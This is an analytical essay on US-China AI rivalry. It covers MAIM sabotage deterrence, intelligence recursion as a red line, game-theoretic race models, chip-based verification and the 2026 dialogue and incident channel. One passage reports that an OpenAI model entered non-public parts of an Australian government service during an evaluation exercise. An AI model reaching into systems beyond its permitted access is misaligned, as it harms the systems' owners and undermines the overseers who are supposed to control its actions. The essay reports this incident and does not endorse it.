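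Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM still requires governments to act on what they see. If real bids for dominance are rare, even fairly good monitoring will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a government examines 1,000 rival projects, of which 5 per cent are real bids. Its monitoring flags 80 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. The government gets 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70 per cent of its alarms are false, and it still misses ten real bids. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

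| Assumption | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original figures | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| Monitoring catches every real bid | 50 | 95 | 66% |
| Monitoring flags only 1% of harmless projects | 40 | about 10 | 19% |
| Half of all projects are real bids | 400 | 50 | 11% |

Better detection of real bids barely helps, because nearly all the projects are harmless. A government would gain more from ways to rule out the harmless ones, which is the main reason inspections are attractive.

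A government might attack even if it knew that most alarms were false. If sabotage always works and 30 per cent of alarms are real, attacking on every alarm is worthwhile on average when domination by a rival would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as the conflict an attack would cause. A government that believes in decisive advantage could easily think it would be. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's reply to the MAIM proposal, warned of this kind of pressure and of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

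### Could sabotage work, and would anyone risk it?

Advanced AI is currently easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Stopping a programme completely is harder. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers watch training closely and can restore a saved copy of a model if someone interferes with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Data centres use more varied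 hardware, and their operators could switch machines off before an attack spread.

Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a programme than to end it. This is less of a defect than Abecassis suggests, because a six-month delay might be enough for a rival six months behind to catch up. Delaney also mentions an easier tactic, which is for China to claim that it has hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the US military might stop trusting the model.

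The saboteur would also have to be willing to risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, citing similar American warnings and the fact that nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if those warnings have deterred cyberattacks on infrastructure, they might also deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

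Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence against a state seeking total dominance, and that seeking such dominance is the real coercion. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will see it this way while commercial AI training is normal and bombing data centres is not. Norms can change, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, and mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. CNAS, an American think tank, already recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to halt a Chinese AGI project.

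Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If a state values success at ten times what it spends on the attempt, trying is worthwhile on average unless sabotage succeeds more than nine times in ten. Abecassis concludes that a threat of sabotage alone would be too weak. The saboteur would have to threaten other things that the state values, which would make war more likely.

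Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, and may choose safer methods if those are less likely to provoke an attack. If it refuses all inspection and carries on, its rivals will at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but these benefits fall short of the stable standoff that the name MAIM suggests.

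The little modelling that exists suggests that sabotage would be continual. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued to develop AI, but more slowly. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but each side does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation is harder to secure here than in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, because each side would still gain from sabotage even if it were certain of the other's restraint.

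Delaney has tried to estimate the overall odds for MAIM. If China expects to lose nearly all its power, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down to avoid a world war. Combined with the 70 per cent for China's expectations, this gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three conditions hold. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and Washington does not back down. They leave out the result MAIM's supporters would most like, in which the threat alone is enough and nobody attacks.

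### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Deterrence requires some idea of what would trigger the threatened response, and MAIM's main proposed red line is intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Decrypt wrote in October that Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in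 the laboratory's recent gains.

None of this is full recursion, but the rise at Anthropic was fast and had no obvious point at which a foreign government should have objected. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. He also thinks recursion comes too late to be a safe red line, since it might produce superintelligence before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have recursion taking months to years. If it proves faster, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier red line. Abecassis finds this circular, because MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and rivals would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

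Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague, as long as governments keep talking and use minor sabotage to signal when a rival has gone too far. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if there were no such risk. The comparison is limited because radar can show where an aircraft is, but a laboratory that had handed its research over to AI might look much the same from outside as it did before. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could see those activities more easily, but stopping them would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits.

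### Protecting AI programmes instead

Researchers at RAND have proposed two alternatives that draw on how the superpowers protected their second-strike forces in the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their goal is for the country to survive the arrival of AGI, however it happens, with as many choices left as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

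Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to achieve much. If China copied the strategy, each side would hide its own programme while trying to learn as much as it could about the other's.

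These proposals would reduce the temptation to attack. But while a rival that doesn't plan to attack can tolerate a hidden missile submarine, it might fear a hidden AI programme itself. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, so neither side will face a sudden defeat that it can prevent only by attacking. If he is wrong, or if Beijing thinks he is, China would have its strongest reason to attack while the United States was still moving its AI out of reach.

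## Arms-race stability: can the AI competition be limited, checked or made less dangerous?

Washington and Moscow slowed their nuclear competition partly through treaties that capped missiles and let each side check the other's. A similar agreement on AI would need terms that Washington and Beijing could both accept and a way for each to verify that the other was complying.

### Is it an arms race?

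Politicians and journalists often call the competition an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label for the competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while a missile has only one use. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, and Heather Roff, who writes about the ethics of military technology, both objected to the label in 2019. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of CNAS also tested the label against military spending, which rivals in an arms race raise unusually fast in response to each other. He cited an estimate that AI research took only about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. Military spending on AI has grown since then, so this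 argument is now weaker than the one about civilian uses.

Because AI has civilian uses, a country that caps it may give up new medicines and cheaper software as well as military power, while a country that scraps 100 missiles loses little beyond their military use. Much of the racing is also unrelated to the rivalry between the two countries. American AI companies compete with one another for customers, and would keep doing so if China dropped out. Prestige may matter too, as it did in the race to the Moon, which one of the works in Hatz's review compares with the AI competition.

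Scholars who reject the "arms race" label still accept that armed forces can race over military AI. If one navy adopts software that picks targets faster, the other has a reason to do the same, whatever happens in the civilian economy. The usual idea of arms-race stability fits this part of the competition fairly well. Scharre worries less about the number of systems than about their quality, since militaries afraid of falling behind may use AI before testing it properly.

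### When restraint pays

A simple game shows why each side's beliefs about what it would gain by racing matter. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race, if winning alone is worth 5** | 5 | 1 |
| **Race, if winning alone is worth 2** | 2 | 1 |

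If racing alone is worth 5, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in RAND's model of sabotage, and trust can't solve it.

Suppose now that racing creates a serious risk of losing control of the AI, which reduces the value of racing alone to 2. A state then prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, but still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, in which neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If racing alone were worth 2.9, that threshold would rise to about 91 per cent. Reassurance is therefore very useful in this version of the game, although it was useless in the first.

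The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams of differing ability compete to build a powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The risk of disaster grows with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions. The model assumes that a totally hostile team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and so has nothing to lose by taking risks.

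Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. In their model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. The results depend on the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of catastrophe and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

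A simplified version shows how the cost of catastrophe affects the decision to race. Suppose the states are equally capable, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 80 per cent of the time, a figure invented for this example, but this includes a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.68 minus 0.12 times the cost of catastrophe, which is less than 0.5 once that cost exceeds 1.5.

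| Cost of catastrophe (a safe victory is worth 1) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Result |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| 4 | Pause | Race | Depends on trust |
| 10 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

In the middle row, a state that fears catastrophe still races against a racing rival, because the rival already exposes it to most of the danger. It would do better to pause only if the harm from a catastrophe exceeded 7.5. Reducing the winner's advantage also makes pausing more attractive. If losing without a catastrophe were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state facing a pausing rival would prefer to pause once the harm exceeded 0.75, rather than 1.5.

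When the states are unequal, a fourth result is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader pauses because it is confident of winning anyway, and the state behind races to overtake it. This weakens the hope that a large American lead would make it safe for both countries to slow down.

The model's assumptions favour restraint more than the paper's title suggests. A state that "pauses" can still win, and its superintelligence then carries no risk, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban. The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys of researchers, whose opinions vary widely. To show that governments may come to fear catastrophe more, the paper cites open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the decision belongs to the two governments, and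 Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Rapid progress in AI could make a loss of control look more likely, which favours a pause. But it also makes superintelligence look more attainable, which in this model encourages racing.

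### What an inspector could count

Verification can help even in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust can't. Suppose two states agree to hold back and one cheats. If its rival discovers this in time and resumes racing, the cheater gets a payoff of 1 instead of 5. Once the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent, cheating is worth less on average than the 3 from keeping the agreement. The rival must discover the cheating early enough, because discovering a secret project after it has succeeded would change nothing.

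Missiles suit this sort of checking. Silos and bombers are visible from satellites, and the New START treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile and count the warheads on it while covers hid their design, so the inspector learned the number the treaty limited and little else.

Inspectors could also count AI chips and data centres. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check those copies against the developer's account of its work. If a country used 1 per cent of its declared chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used only 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 26 per cent.

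Sampling doesn't help with chips that a country never declares. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the country's borders, because Chinese organisations can rent computing power abroad, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A limit on chips would also weaken with time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much effective computing after three years. The limit also wouldn't control how a country used its chips, since the same ones can run weather forecasts and targeting programs.

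Inspectors could learn more by examining the models and the code, but few governments would let them. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain arms control through two properties of a technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widespread, a close look exposes much more than the agreement covers. AI has both problems. Close inspection also risks theft, since anyone who copies the file containing a model has the finished product, whereas an inspector can't build a missile just from seeing one.

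One proposed way around this is to build the inspection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, describes a second processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It would check the chip's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and could confirm compliance without revealing the model. The design would be public so that both governments could look for hidden functions.

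This is the most promising answer to the secrecy problem, but it depends on hardware that both countries trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. China is also trying to make its own chips, and Washington would have to trust those. Older chips without the second processor would stay in use for years. A government that owned the protected chips would also have the time and money to try to open them.

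Even with good verification, the two countries would have to agree on where to set the limit. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced that China may buy under licence, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He also thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. A cap at present levels would therefore preserve the American lead, while an equal cap would require Washington to give up an advantage it now protects with export controls. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, is a discouraging precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable competition would look like.

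Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, acknowledged many of these difficulties in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They pointed out that private companies lead AI development, that it moves faster than nuclear technology did and that its products are harder to see. They still wanted Washington and Beijing to start early, because Cold War leaders had found ways to limit the most dangerous weapons while competing over almost everything else. As modest first steps, they proposed talks between the two presidents and advice from American and Chinese scientists, with an international agency perhaps following later. So far the two governments have held some of these talks.

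### The dialogue and the incident channel

Governments that can't agree on limits can still adopt confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as hotlines and notifications that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Washington and Beijing announced two in September 2026, after President Trump received President Xi at the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue is not confined to systems that exceed human ability.

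The governments had already held one exchange. China's commerce ministry said it took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next one was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. On 10 November Bessent said Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The two presidents met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026),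 an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next exchange as set for November. By early December neither government seemed to have announced a separate session. They may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or the exchange may have been delayed.

By the American account, the Shenzhen meeting produced a promise about human control that would go beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua gives only Xi's general remark that AI should always remain under human control. Neither side has explained how the promise will work, according to the headline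 of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A promise to keep weapons under human control would be very hard to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval before it fires can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. In a 2019 article, Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear history. Two are hopeful: established norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised groups of experts can push governments towards arms control. The third is that complicated systems have accidents that nobody foresees, so a promise of human control is not enough to make them safe, even if both sides are honest.

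Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental escalation less likely. This seems right. The channel would give Beijing no evidence about whether an American laboratory was racing, so it does little for arms-race stability, though it could do more for crisis stability.

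In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American cyberattack. A quick message through the channel could prevent that. But the company would first have to notice what its model had done and tell Washington. Washington would then have to admit the mistake to a rival, and Beijing would have to believe it, although a government caught spying might send the same message.

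Neither government has said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. Washington and Moscow were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

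Chinese officials may also not answer a hotline. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, is among those who doubt that hotlines with Beijing work. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have sometimes compared such arrangements to seat belts for reckless drivers, because they make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. That objection is weaker when the message concerns an accident with the sender's own AI, since both sides would want to know quickly that it was not an attack.

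The dialogue may achieve more than the channel if it deals with testing. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release, and Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, also wants them to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The two sides would not need to agree on who may lead. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, suggests starting with simple methods, because sharing more complex technology requires close technical work and enough trust to risk exposing secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise proposes limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Even this could backfire, since in a model by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, investment in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.
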